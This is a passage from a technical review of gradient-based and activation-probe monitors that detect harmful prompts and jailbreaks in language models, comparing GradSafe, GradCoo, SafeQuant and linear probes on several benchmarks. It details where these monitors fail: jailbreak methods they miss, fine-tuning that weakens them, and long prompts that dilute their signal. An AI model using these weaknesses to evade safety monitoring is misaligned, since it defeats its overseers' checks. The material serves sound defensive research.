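| LLaMA-3-8B, ARC-Challenge, median (hidden states) | 0.944 | 33% | 66% |

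The gap below an eigenvalue cannot be larger than the eigenvalue itself, so in the last two cases only the most dominant features are guaranteed to survive. A feature that separates a handful of harmful prompts from a thousand harmless ones would probably have a small eigenvalue and so no guarantee. These limits describe the worst case, and a feature can survive without meeting them, but a developer who relies on such a feature would need to check it directly.

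### Conditions for reusing a monitor

A stored direction can be reused with any confidence only if the weights have changed little, and the BoolQ results show that 1% is not obviously small enough. If the weights move by Δ, the gradient of input x changes by approximately H(x)Δ, where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. In the toy network, moving the weights by 1%, from v = 2 and w = 3 to v = 2.03 and w = 3.02, changes input 3's score from 39 to 39.36, also about 1%. But in a deep network, changes in many layers can combine, so the size of the weight change is a poor substitute for measuring the gradients.

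A monitor also needs a feature that stands out from the rest of the kernel. For an eNTK feature found without labels, there must be a clear gap between its eigenvalue and the neighbouring eigenvalues. For a supervised monitor, the change in the kernel must be small compared with the eigenvalues of the directions the monitor uses.

Both conditions have to hold on data similar to what the monitor was fitted to and will be used on. Since H(x) depends on the input, the same weight change can affect some prompts and not others. Suppose one group of ReLU units responds only to financial text and another only to harmful requests. Training on harmful requests would then change only the second group. The kernel on financial text would stay the same, with a cosine of 1, but the gradients the monitor relies on would change.

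The most direct check is to score a few hundred held-out labelled prompts on both checkpoints. A drop in AUROC would mean the monitor has lost some of its ability to rank prompts. If the AUROC holds but the false positive rate at the old threshold has changed, the developer only has to choose a new threshold. This test covers changes in direction, size and error signal together, and it takes far less compute than calculating a large kernel.

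The published measurements do not cover the most relevant kinds of training. Wang and colleagues, Kowsher and Chen, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues all used supervised training on ordinary language tasks, and none measured the kernel during long reinforcement learning, safety training, or training that changes which requests a model refuses. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* found that reinforcement learning left the eNTK almost unchanged, which is encouraging, but that method rewards answers that a program can verify and does not target refusals.

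The kernel probably changes more when training targets refusals, because a model that learns to refuse requests it used to answer has to change its outputs a great deal on the prompts that a harmfulness monitor is meant to catch. Malladi and colleagues expect kernel behaviour in the opposite situation, where the model's answers are nearly right before fine-tuning begins.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a monitor based on loss gradients, even if the output gradients do not change. Suppose a model has two possible answers, and someone fine-tunes it to stop refusing. If the probability of the stand-in answer "Sure" on a harmful prompt rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss gradient shrinks to a ninth of its length, and the prompt's score could fall below the threshold just as the model starts to comply.

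## GradSafe and the detection of harmful prompts by gradients

GradSafe, the best-known gradient monitor for harmful requests, uses "Sure" as its stand-in label. It builds on an observation that Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) made about Llama-2-7B-chat, a model that Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. When they paired harmful prompts with the answer "Sure", the loss gradients were similar to one another in certain parts of the model, while harmless prompts produced different gradients there. Their detector needs four example prompts and no training. They proposed using it to screen users' requests and to find harmful examples in data that customers submit for fine-tuning.

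### From a prompt to a score

GradSafe places the prompt after a short instruction, appends "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss. It then splits each weight matrix's gradient into rows and, separately, into columns. In Llama-2-7B this gives 1,359,872 rows and 1,138,688 columns, for a total of 2,498,560 slices. These counts match the seven weight matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so the slices don't include the embedding and unembedding matrices.

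Xie and colleagues chose the useful slices with four reference prompts. The two harmless ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. The two harmful ones ask for fake news and for pornography, the latter through a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The procedure for each slice is:

1. Average the gradients of the two harmful prompts to get a reference.
2. Compute the cosine between each of the four prompts' gradients and the reference.
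3. Subtract the harmless prompts' average cosine from the harmful prompts' average, and keep the slice if the gap is greater than 1.

About 200,000 slices pass, or 11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradient slices and the stored references, and GradSafe flags the prompt if its score exceeds 0.25. With only three slices and cosines of 0.7, 0.4 and −0.2, the score would be 0.3, so GradSafe would flag the prompt.

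A variant called GradSafe-Adapt replaces the plain average of the cosines with a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each slice from labelled prompts.

### Results on ToxicChat and XSTest

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on two datasets. ToxicChat contains prompts that people sent to a chatbot, and 366 of the 5,083 in its test set are harmful. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones written to look harmful. The table gives the AUPRC. Random scores would give an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful prompts.

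| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Random scores | 0.07 | 0.44 |

Among the competitors that give a continuous score, Llama Guard did best. Meta made it by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on about 10,000 examples, whereas GradSafe got better results from a model of the same size with almost no data. Xie and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether each prompt was safe. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was slightly higher than GradSafe's on XSTest (0.921 against 0.900) and lower on ToxicChat (0.604 against 0.707).

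At its threshold, GradSafe caught 67% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat and 95% of those in XSTest. Judging by its precision, it also flagged about 1.7% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 12.8% of those in XSTest. It raised false alarms much more often when harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, as they do in XSTest.

Training on ToxicChat raised GradSafe's AUPRC on that dataset to 0.816. With a fifth of the training data, GradSafe-Adapt matched a version of Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it. Neither experiment included an activation probe trained on the same labels, which would have tested whether the gradients were necessary.

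When Xie and colleagues treated the whole gradient as one vector instead of slicing it, the AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633. This ablation both brought back the slices that had failed the filter and stopped weighting the slices equally. In a single vector, the slices with the largest gradients dominate the cosine similarity.

The choice of harmful reference prompts also mattered. With two drawn at random from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, and with all ten it was 0.932. Changing the harmless reference prompts hardly affected the AUPRC.

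### The kernel reading of a slice cosine

The outer-product form of a layer's gradient shows what these cosines measure. Suppose first that only one token position contributes. If h is the activation vector entering the layer and δ is the error signal, row i of the gradient is δᵢh and column j is hⱼδ. For a second prompt with h′ and δ′, the cosines are therefore

cos(row i) = sign(δᵢδ′ᵢ) · cos(h, h′),

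cos(column j) = sign(hⱼh′ⱼ) · cos(δ, δ′).

For a given matrix, the cosine between two prompts' gradients is the same in every row, up to a sign. A matrix with 4,096 rows therefore provides one activation similarity and 4,096 signs, each positive if the two prompts' error signals have the same sign at that row and negative if they differ. If the activations have a cosine of 0.8 and the error signals agree in sign at three of four selected rows, the average row cosine is 0.8 × (3 − 1)/4 = 0.4.

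Real slices are less uniform, since the gradient sums contributions from every token and GradSafe's reference averages two prompts. The single-position case still explains what the filter selects. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the gap can exceed 1 only if the harmless prompts have a negative average cosine with the harmful reference. For a row, a negative cosine means that either the activations point in opposing directions or the error signal has changed sign. Activations of different prompts usually have much in common, so a sign change is the more likely cause.

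GradSafe therefore tends to select slices whose gradient reverses between harmful and harmless prompts. If a small update to the weights in such a slice makes "Sure" less likely after a harmful prompt, it makes "Sure" more likely after a harmless one.

GradSafe chooses among 2.5 million slices using only four prompts. If all four had similar activations but error signals with random signs, the two harmful prompts would agree in sign in half of the rows, and both harmless prompts would have the opposite sign in a quarter of those. About 12.5% of rows would then pass by chance, close to the 11.78% that did, so passing the filter is weak evidence that a slice is related to safety. GradSafe's accuracy on new prompts is better evidence, though averaging over 200,000 slices could produce that accuracy even if most of them were noise.

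### Dependence on refusal

The error signal depends on what the model would have answered instead of "Sure". Let wₖ be the vector of output weights for token k and pₖ the probability of that token. At the activations entering the output layer, the error signal is

Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_Sure,

which points from the weights for "Sure" towards the average weights of the tokens the model expects. After a harmful prompt, a model with refusal training expects the start of a refusal. After a harmless one, it expects the start of a helpful answer.

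Suppose a model has three possible answers, "Sure", "Sorry" and "Here", and a hidden unit whose output weights to them are 0, 1 and −1. After a harmful prompt, the answers' probabilities are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, so the unit's error signal is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. After a harmless prompt, they are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, so the signal is 0.05 − 0.65 = −0.60. The filter detects this change of sign. A model that had never learned to refuse might give both prompts the probabilities of the harmless one, and the signal would then be −0.60 for both.

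This predicts that detection should weaken in models without refusal training, although some differences between the prompts' activations would remain. Xie and colleagues tested it by running GradSafe on the pretrained Llama-2-7B, before Meta's alignment training. The AUPRC on XSTest dropped from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from random scores. They had conjectured that the pattern arises because the gradient for a harmful prompt with "Sure" works against the model's alignment.

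The pretrained model also has not been trained to follow instructions, so "Sure" may not be its natural reply to any prompt. A cleaner test would use a model that follows instructions but never learned to refuse.

The GradSafe experiment with other stand-in labels is consistent with the same explanation. "I'm Sorry" gave an AUPRC of 0.914, almost as good as "Sure". In a model with only the answers "Sure" and "Sorry", as in the earlier example, switching the label reverses every prompt's gradient and changes its length, but leaves the cosines between the gradients unchanged. With a larger vocabulary, the cosines change only to the extent that other answers have appreciable probability.

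The label "I" scored only 0.687. Many refusals and many helpful answers both begin with "I", so this label doesn't distinguish refusal from compliance. Xie and colleagues similarly argue that a neutral answer doesn't engage the parameters relevant to safety.

If the signal comes from refusal, a simpler monitor could let the model answer and check whether it refuses. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) reports figures for this baseline, averaged over several models. On XSTest, GradSafe was clearly more selective, with a precision of 86% at a recall of 95%, while refusals during ordinary decoding had a precision of 63% at a recall of 96.5%. But XSTest is a hard test for the baseline because its harmless prompts are designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The probability of a refusal would be a finer-grained baseline than a yes-or-no check, and computing it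 requires only a forward pass.

### GradCoo and the sign of the gradient

GradSafe compares gradients by cosine similarity, which depends on their signs. In *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that this misses prompts whose gradients are large in the same places but differ in sign. Their method, GradCoo, is the first notable successor to GradSafe. It splits the gradient by model component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, normalises each component's gradient by its standard deviation, and discards the signs by taking absolute values.

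GradCoo compares a new prompt with both a harmful and a harmless reference, built from the same four prompts that GradSafe uses. If s_u is the inner product with the harmful reference and s_s the inner product with the harmless one, the component's score is

s_u / (s_u + s_s).

The prompt's score is the average over components. With Llama-2-7B-chat, GradCoo had an AUPRC of 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest, compared with 0.755 and 0.936 for GradSafe. GradCoo was also less sensitive to the choice of reference prompts. Its AUPRC on XSTest ranged from 0.940 to 0.960 across six different affirmative answers.

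The ablation had much larger effects than these gains. On XSTest, the AUPRC fell to 0.575 without absolute values, 0.571 without normalisation and 0.585 without either. GradSafe reached 0.936 with signed gradients, so keeping the signs does not always hurt detection.

The formula likely explains why the method fails without absolute values. The ratio makes sense only if both inner products are positive. With s_u = 2 and s_s = 1 it is 0.67, but with s_s = −1.9 it is 20, and with s_s = −2.1 it is −20. A single component whose products nearly cancel can therefore dominate the average. The ratio can also be wrong when the products don't cancel. A gradient that opposes the harmful reference more strongly than the harmless one, with s_u = −3 and s_s = −1, scores 0.75, the same as if the products were 3 and 1.

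GradSafe avoids this problem because it averages cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, and selects slices whose signs are informative. Taking absolute values would remove most of the information in those signs. At a single token position, row i would become |δᵢ| times the vector of absolute activations, so the cosine between two such rows would not depend on the error signals. The ablation therefore shows that GradCoo's ratio needs positive inputs, but it leaves open whether signed gradients would work with a difference such as s_u − s_s.

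The drop without normalisation is harder to explain. Absolute values keep the ratio between 0 and 1. If normalisation only divides a component's gradient by a constant, leaving it out changes how much that component affects the average but not how it ranks prompts. Some components could saturate near 0 or 1 and stop contributing, but a fall almost to chance is still surprising.

With entrywise absolute values, the similarity of two prompts at a single position is (|h|·|h′|)(|δ|·|δ′|). This measures whether the two prompts have large activations in the same units and large error signals in the same units. It is no longer the neural tangent kernel, so a high score does not predict how a small weight update would affect the prompt.

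Yang and colleagues also tried other models, including 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On XSTest, GradCoo's F1 score with these models was 11 to 33 points higher than the score from asking the same model directly whether a prompt was safe. The gain was slight for Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, which may mean that small models do not represent the distinction between safe and unsafe prompts clearly enough.

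### SafeQuant

GradSafe and GradCoo use very little labelled data, whereas *SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier. For each neuron in the last five layers, SafeQuant marks the 200 incoming connections with the largest absolute gradients, computed with "Sure" as the label, and discards the gradient values. It then compresses the resulting matrix of ones and zeros by clustering and classifies it with a support vector machine.

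SafeQuant had an F1 score of 0.85 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.71 for GradSafe. GradSafe did better on XSTest, scoring 0.90 against SafeQuant's 0.85. The largest differences appeared with Llama-3-8B on two sets of more elaborate prompts. GradSafe scored 0.45 on WildJailbreak and 0.23 on WordGame, while SafeQuant scored 0.85 and 0.80.

SafeQuant was trained on 80% of each of these two datasets and GradSafe on none of either, so much of the gap may come from labels. A control that kept random gradients instead of the largest ones also suggests this on WildJailbreak, where it scored 0.84, almost equal to the full method. On WordGame, however, it scored only 0.65. SafeQuant did generalise across topics. When Padakandla and colleagues left one category of harm out of the WordGame training data, accuracy on that category was between 86% and 97%.

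At each token position, the gradient is an outer product of the error signal and the activations, so it is unclear how much the classifier learns from the error signal. The absolute gradients of a neuron's incoming weights are |δᵢ||hⱼ|, and |δᵢ| is the same for all of them, so the 200 largest belong to the connections with the 200 largest absolute activations. Summing over tokens makes the selection depend on the error signal too, but a mask of the largest activations would still be an obvious control, and it needs no backward pass. Padakandla and colleagues suggest that activation methods may be less reliable, but they don't test one.

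### A second anchor and a preset refusal

Chiniya and colleagues compute two gradients for each prompt, one with the label "Sure" and one with the label "Sorry" (they call these labels anchors), and flag the prompt only if both gradients resemble their harmful references. If a prompt is flagged, their method, Gradient-Controlled Decoding, forces the reply to begin with a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't", whatever the sampling settings, and lets the model continue from there.

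The headline 52% reduction in false positives compared with GradSafe holds only on XSTest, where false positives fell from 7.11% to 3.33% and recall fell from 95% to 91%. On ToxicChat, false positives rose from 1.55% to 2.54% and recall rose from 66% to 73%. These false-positive percentages fit the published precision and recall only if they are shares of all prompts, not just the harmless ones. As a share of harmless prompts, false positives fell from 12.8% to 6.0% on XSTest and rose from 1.7% to 2.7% on ToxicChat.

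If everything else stays the same, adding a second condition cannot increase the number of flags, so something else must have changed on ToxicChat. The method also uses 20 reference prompts instead of four and has its own thresholds, and either difference could be responsible. Chiniya and colleagues say that they set the thresholds on the reference prompts, but they also describe choosing thresholds from precision–recall curves for ToxicChat and XSTest. If they used those curves, the test data influenced the results.

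The earlier argument about labels also suggests that the second anchor adds little information. In a model with two answers, the cosines under "Sure" and "Sorry" are identical, so anything new has to come from the probabilities of other answers.

Chiniya and colleagues' comparison includes one activation method, SCANS, which classifies prompts by a refusal direction in the model's activations. They used published refusal rates to calculate an F1 of 92.6% for SCANS on XSTest, slightly above the 91.7% of their own method. On this one benchmark, the two gradients showed no advantage over a single direction in activation space.

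False alarms also depended on the model. In single-model tests on ToxicChat, they were 7.4% with both Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3.2-3B, and between 12.4% and 15.2% with three Qwen3 models. These are apparently percentages of all prompts, since the published figures fit a sample of 500 prompts, 182 of them harmful. If that was the sample, the detector flagged about 12% of the harmless prompts with either Llama model and roughly a fifth to a quarter with the Qwen3 models.

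### Grad Detect and hallucination

The same technique can detect properties other than harm. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses it to predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly, answer incorrectly (a hallucination) or decline to answer. The method takes gradients for the stand-in answers "Sure" and "Unfortunately" and computes the cosine similarity between each layer's gradient and the average gradients for the three outcomes. A small Transformer then predicts the outcome from these similarities.

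Across 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets, Grad Detect distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 71% to 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It predicted whether the model would decline to answer with 94% to 99% accuracy. This second result is to be expected if gradients on affirmative and negative openings mainly reflect the model's inclination to answer. Kamat and colleagues report no baselines for this prediction; a natural one would be the probability of each opening.

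Grad Detect, which uses gradients, predicted whether answers were correct better than a probe on activations did. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for the probe. But the probe used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used every layer and a different type of classifier. Restricting Grad Detect to the last five layers lowered its AUROC by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the number of layers is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Training a probe on the activations of those five layers would test this directly.

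In an ablation by Kamat and colleagues with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 76.2% with all layers, 75.1% with the last five and 74.0% with the first five. Measured above the 50% expected from guessing, the last five layers retained 96% of the gain and the first five retained 92%. The information is therefore available throughout the network, with a slight advantage for the later layers. This is weaker than their conclusion that the last five layers concentrate over 97% of the signal. It is still reasonable to use only the last few layers, because their gradients take the least computation.

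### Independent tests on newer models and jailbreaks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GradSafe in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* without proposing a competing detector. They assembled 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. The table shows the results on these prompts before any jailbreak was applied.

| Detector | Accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
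|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 93% | 97% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 95% | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI o3 (a reasoning model) | 93% | 99% | 14% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 86% | 77% | 5% |

GradSafe's false positive rate is close to the 12.8% implied by the original XSTest results, so its performance on plain requests seems to replicate. Llama Guard caught almost as many harmful prompts as GradSafe, with half as many false positives.

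GradSafe was much less dependable on jailbreaks. Across nine attack methods aimed at Llama-3.1-8B, it caught between 0% and 97% of the prompts, and less than 20% for six of the methods. Llama Guard caught between 56% and 99%. Xin and colleagues attribute GradSafe's failures to its reliance on a meaningful question paired with an answer that starts with "Sure".

In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GradSafe let through 63% of jailbreak prompts on average, with rates from 5% to 99% across six attack methods. Llama Guard let through 70% when given only the prompt.

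Their figures also allow a more direct check of the dependence on refusal. In one test of 1,000 hand-written jailbreak prompts, 78 succeeded against Llama-3 without any guard. GradSafe blocked 39% of the 1,000 but stopped only one of those 78, while Llama Guard blocked 44% and stopped 17. Almost all the prompts GradSafe caught were ones Llama-3 would have refused anyway, as one would expect of a detector whose signal comes from the model's tendency to refuse.

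Both evaluations report results at a single threshold. Xie and colleagues chose 0.25 for Llama-2, and a new threshold might catch some of the prompts missed on Llama-3. It would not help much with attacks whose prompts score no higher than harmless ones. AUROC or AUPRC on the same prompts would show how well GradSafe ranks them.

Zhang and colleagues' own detector, SelfGrader, uses the same model as GradSafe but no gradients. It asks the model to grade how malicious a prompt is and then how benign it is, supplies graded examples, and combines the probabilities of the possible numerical grades. It let through 2.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 1.9% of harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues had more reason to tune their own detector than GradSafe, but the gap between the two is large. Llama-3 evidently has information about these prompts that GradSafe fails to extract.

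### The cost of a backward pass

A gradient monitor requires access to the model's weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, notes that methods working on a model's internals have limited applicability for this reason. A company that runs its own closed model could use a gradient monitor, but its customers could not. Activation probes have the same restriction, but gradient monitors also need more computation and memory.

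In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its weights by the activations. The backward pass multiplies the transposed weights by the error signal, and the weight gradient is then computed from the activations and error signals. Each of these two steps takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so a full gradient adds roughly two forward passes' worth. A monitor that uses the gradients of only a few matrices can skip most of the weight-gradient computation, and if those matrices are all in the top layers, the backward pass can stop there.

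Kamat and colleagues' measurements on Qwen2.5-3B match this estimate. The ordinary forward pass took 45 milliseconds. Grad Detect, which differentiates one matrix per layer, brought the total to 92 milliseconds, and the version that uses the last five layers took 68. Reading the model's confidence from its output added only 2 milliseconds.

Published timings for GradSafe are much worse:

- Zhang and colleagues measured a delay of 3.23 seconds and 50.6 gigabytes of extra GPU memory on Llama-3-8B. Llama Guard took 0.71 seconds and 22.2 gigabytes. On graphics cards with 48 gigabytes each, GradSafe ran out of memory with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B.
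- Xin and colleagues list 40.67 seconds per sample for GradSafe and 0.028 for Llama Guard on multi-turn conversations. Their text gives the same numbers in milliseconds, but 0.028 milliseconds is far too short for a model of Llama Guard's size.

Chiniya and colleagues, by contrast, report that their two-anchor method adds only 13 to 18 milliseconds to the 80 to 101 milliseconds before the first word of a reply. The method uses two backward passes, each of which should take about as long as processing the prompt, so the small delay is hard to explain unless the implementation differentiates only a small part of the model.

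Some of GradSafe's memory use comes from its implementation. The gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the detector then compares hundreds of thousands of slices of it. GradSafe could instead store the activations and error signals and compute the slice cosines from them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, these use less memory than the matrix's full gradient for prompts of up to 2,047 tokens.

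The forward-mode shortcut for linear monitors does not apply directly, because each cosine divides by the length of its own gradient slice. A monitor that used unnormalised inner products with fixed references could avoid the backward pass, but it would no longer weight the slices equally.

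## Activation probes for harmful intent and the standard they set

Anyone who can compute a model's gradients can also read its activations, so probes on those activations are the natural alternative to GradSafe and its successors. Google DeepMind's research has already led to the use of such probes in public versions of Gemini. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that probes separate plainly harmful prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but often fail when harmless prompts share a topic with harmful ones or when prompts are very long. A gradient monitor is worth its extra computation only if it avoids some of those failures.

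### How a probe works and what it costs

At every layer, a language model holds a vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream. To build a probe, a developer picks a layer and records these vectors for a few hundred labelled prompts. Because prompts differ in length, the developer also has to pool each prompt's vectors into one, for instance by averaging them, taking the largest value of each entry across tokens, or keeping only the last token's vector.

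The simplest probe uses the average harmful vector minus the average harmless one as its direction. Suppose these averages are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0, 2), or (0.71, 0, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. A new prompt with activations (2, 5, 2) scores 2.83. The point halfway between the averages scores 2.12, so a threshold there would flag the prompt. The second activation has no effect on the score.

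Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so a probe needs about 4,000 multiplications to score a token, compared with about 8 billion for the forward pass. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) puts the added delay at about 4 milliseconds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the same prompts. Computing a full gradient adds about as much computation as two forward passes.

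### Accuracy on twelve models

Llorente-Saguer fitted probes to 12 small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each. The test included two collections of harmful prompts not used for fitting, and the harmless prompts from XSTest, which contain alarming words. The table compares the probes' average results with those of three language models fine-tuned to detect unsafe content.

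| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, optimised direction | 0.982 | 80% |
| Probe, difference of averages | 0.975 | 71% |
| Probe, angle to a fitted direction | 0.962 | 61% |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 93% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 30% |

The three probes have similar AUROCs, but at a 1% false positive rate the best one misses 20% of harmful prompts and the worst misses 39%. These miss rates are rough because the threshold depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring prompts among the test's 750 harmless ones.

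Such a test can easily go wrong if the harmful and harmless prompts differ in formatting. In the fitting set, all the harmful prompts ended with a full stop, and almost none of the harmless ones did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark would have had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from every prompt.

The choice of pooling affects the probe's direction as well as its accuracy. In the four models trained to follow instructions, the direction from the largest activations across the prompt was 73 degrees from the direction at the last token of the chat template. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and refitted the probes, AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for the last-token probe but changed by no more than 0.02 for the probes using the largest activations. Both kinds of probe detect harmful prompts well, so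 a probe's accuracy doesn't show that its direction is the model's only representation of harm. The last-token probe was more accurate, with an average TPR of 91% at 1% FPR.

Removing refusal also had little effect on detection. Llorente-Saguer tested "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to suppress the activation direction that triggers refusals. Detection AUROC on these models was within 0.003 of that on the originals. It was almost as high on pretrained models, which had not yet been trained to refuse, with differences of at most 0.013 within a model family.

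This is the clearest known advantage of probes over GradSafe, which was not far above chance on XSTest when it used a pretrained model. The comparison isn't exact, because the models, prompts and measures all differ and GradSafe uses only four examples. Running GradSafe on an abliterated model would show more directly how much it depends on refusals.

### Base rates and GradSafe's false positives

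Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a small false positive rate produces mostly false alarms. If a share π of prompts is harmful and a monitor has true positive rate R and false positive rate F, then its precision is

P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

In the earlier example, one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Its precision is about 8%. Its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half its flags to be correct.

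The estimate that GradSafe flags 1.7% of ToxicChat's harmless prompts comes from solving the formula for F:

F = R · (1 − P)/P · π/(1 − π).

Xie and colleagues measured a precision of 75.3% and a recall of 66.7% for GradSafe, which means it caught about 244 harmful prompts and raised about 80 false alarms on 4,717 harmless ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, instead of one in 14, GradSafe's precision would be about 4%. At the same one-in-1,000 rate, Llorente-Saguer's best probe, which has a true positive rate of 80% at a 1% false positive rate, would have a precision of about 7%.

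Neither figure rules out a monitor whose flags lead to a second check. Out of a million prompts, the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 11,000 for that check. If a slower classifier caught 90% of the harmful prompts among them and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, 810 of the 910 final flags would be correct. This calculation is optimistic, since the second classifier is probably more likely to wrongly flag harmless prompts that the first one wrongly flagged.

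Kramár and colleagues tried this arrangement, sending only prompts with intermediate probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination sent on about 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

The calculations also assume that the false positive rate measured in testing holds in use, and for probes it often doesn't. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports on a probe whose threshold was meant to block 1% of a general collection of instructions but blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark.

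### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Harmless prompts are hardest to classify when they share a subject with harmful ones. An analyst who asks how a piece of malware spreads uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to spread it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can tell such requests apart. Language models wrote pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and in a similar form. Schwarz reviewed and labelled each pair by hand.

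Schwarz used probes that were differences of averages, as in Llorente-Saguer's study, and fitted them to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. After setting each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of ordinary harmful prompts, Schwarz applied it unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary prompts | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
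|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

At the same thresholds, no probe blocked more than 3 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, so the XSTest results did not reveal the problem. XSTest's harmless prompts often use an alarming word in an unrelated sense, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", whereas the harmless requests in Schwarz's pairs are about a dangerous subject.

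Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases. This isn't enough for a usable threshold. Suppose the harmful requests in two pairs score 5 and 3, and their harmless partners score 4 and 2. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one that scores 4. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%.

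More flexible classifiers trained on the same ordinary prompts made the opposite mistake. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

However, the activations do contain the distinction. Classifiers trained on other matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of pairs. A whitened difference of averages reached 0.945 to 0.974 when fitted to about 3,000 requests from 43 categories, with no matched pairs. With a threshold set on separate requests from the same collection, the whitened probes and a related method caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of harmless ones.

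Topic is probably one of the largest sources of variation in the activations, so whitening may have helped by giving it less weight. But the whitened probes were also trained on more varied data and used a different pooling method, and any of these changes could explain the gain.

A classifier that counted words and word pairs also reached 0.955 when trained on matched pairs. Much of the difference between the requests was therefore in their wording, perhaps because language models wrote them. On the main set, using activations was not measurably better than using text alone.

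Comparing a monitor with a text-only classifier is a useful check. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest to train a text classifier and probes on the activations of four pretrained models. On held-out types of XSTest prompt, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the text classifier. On OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's fell to 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, but no more than 3% of ordinary instructions.

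### Long prompts and conversations

Averaging activations over a prompt works badly when the harmful part is a small fraction of a long prompt. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 on a probe, and each token of ordinary computer code scores −0.1. The request alone averages 4, but adding 900,000 tokens of code brings the average to almost exactly −0.1.

Kramár and colleagues found this failure in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code. An attention probe averages over tokens using learned weights, while MultiMax uses only the highest-scoring token. Their selected probe computes the weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The table's last column gives a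 weighted error over all their tests, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
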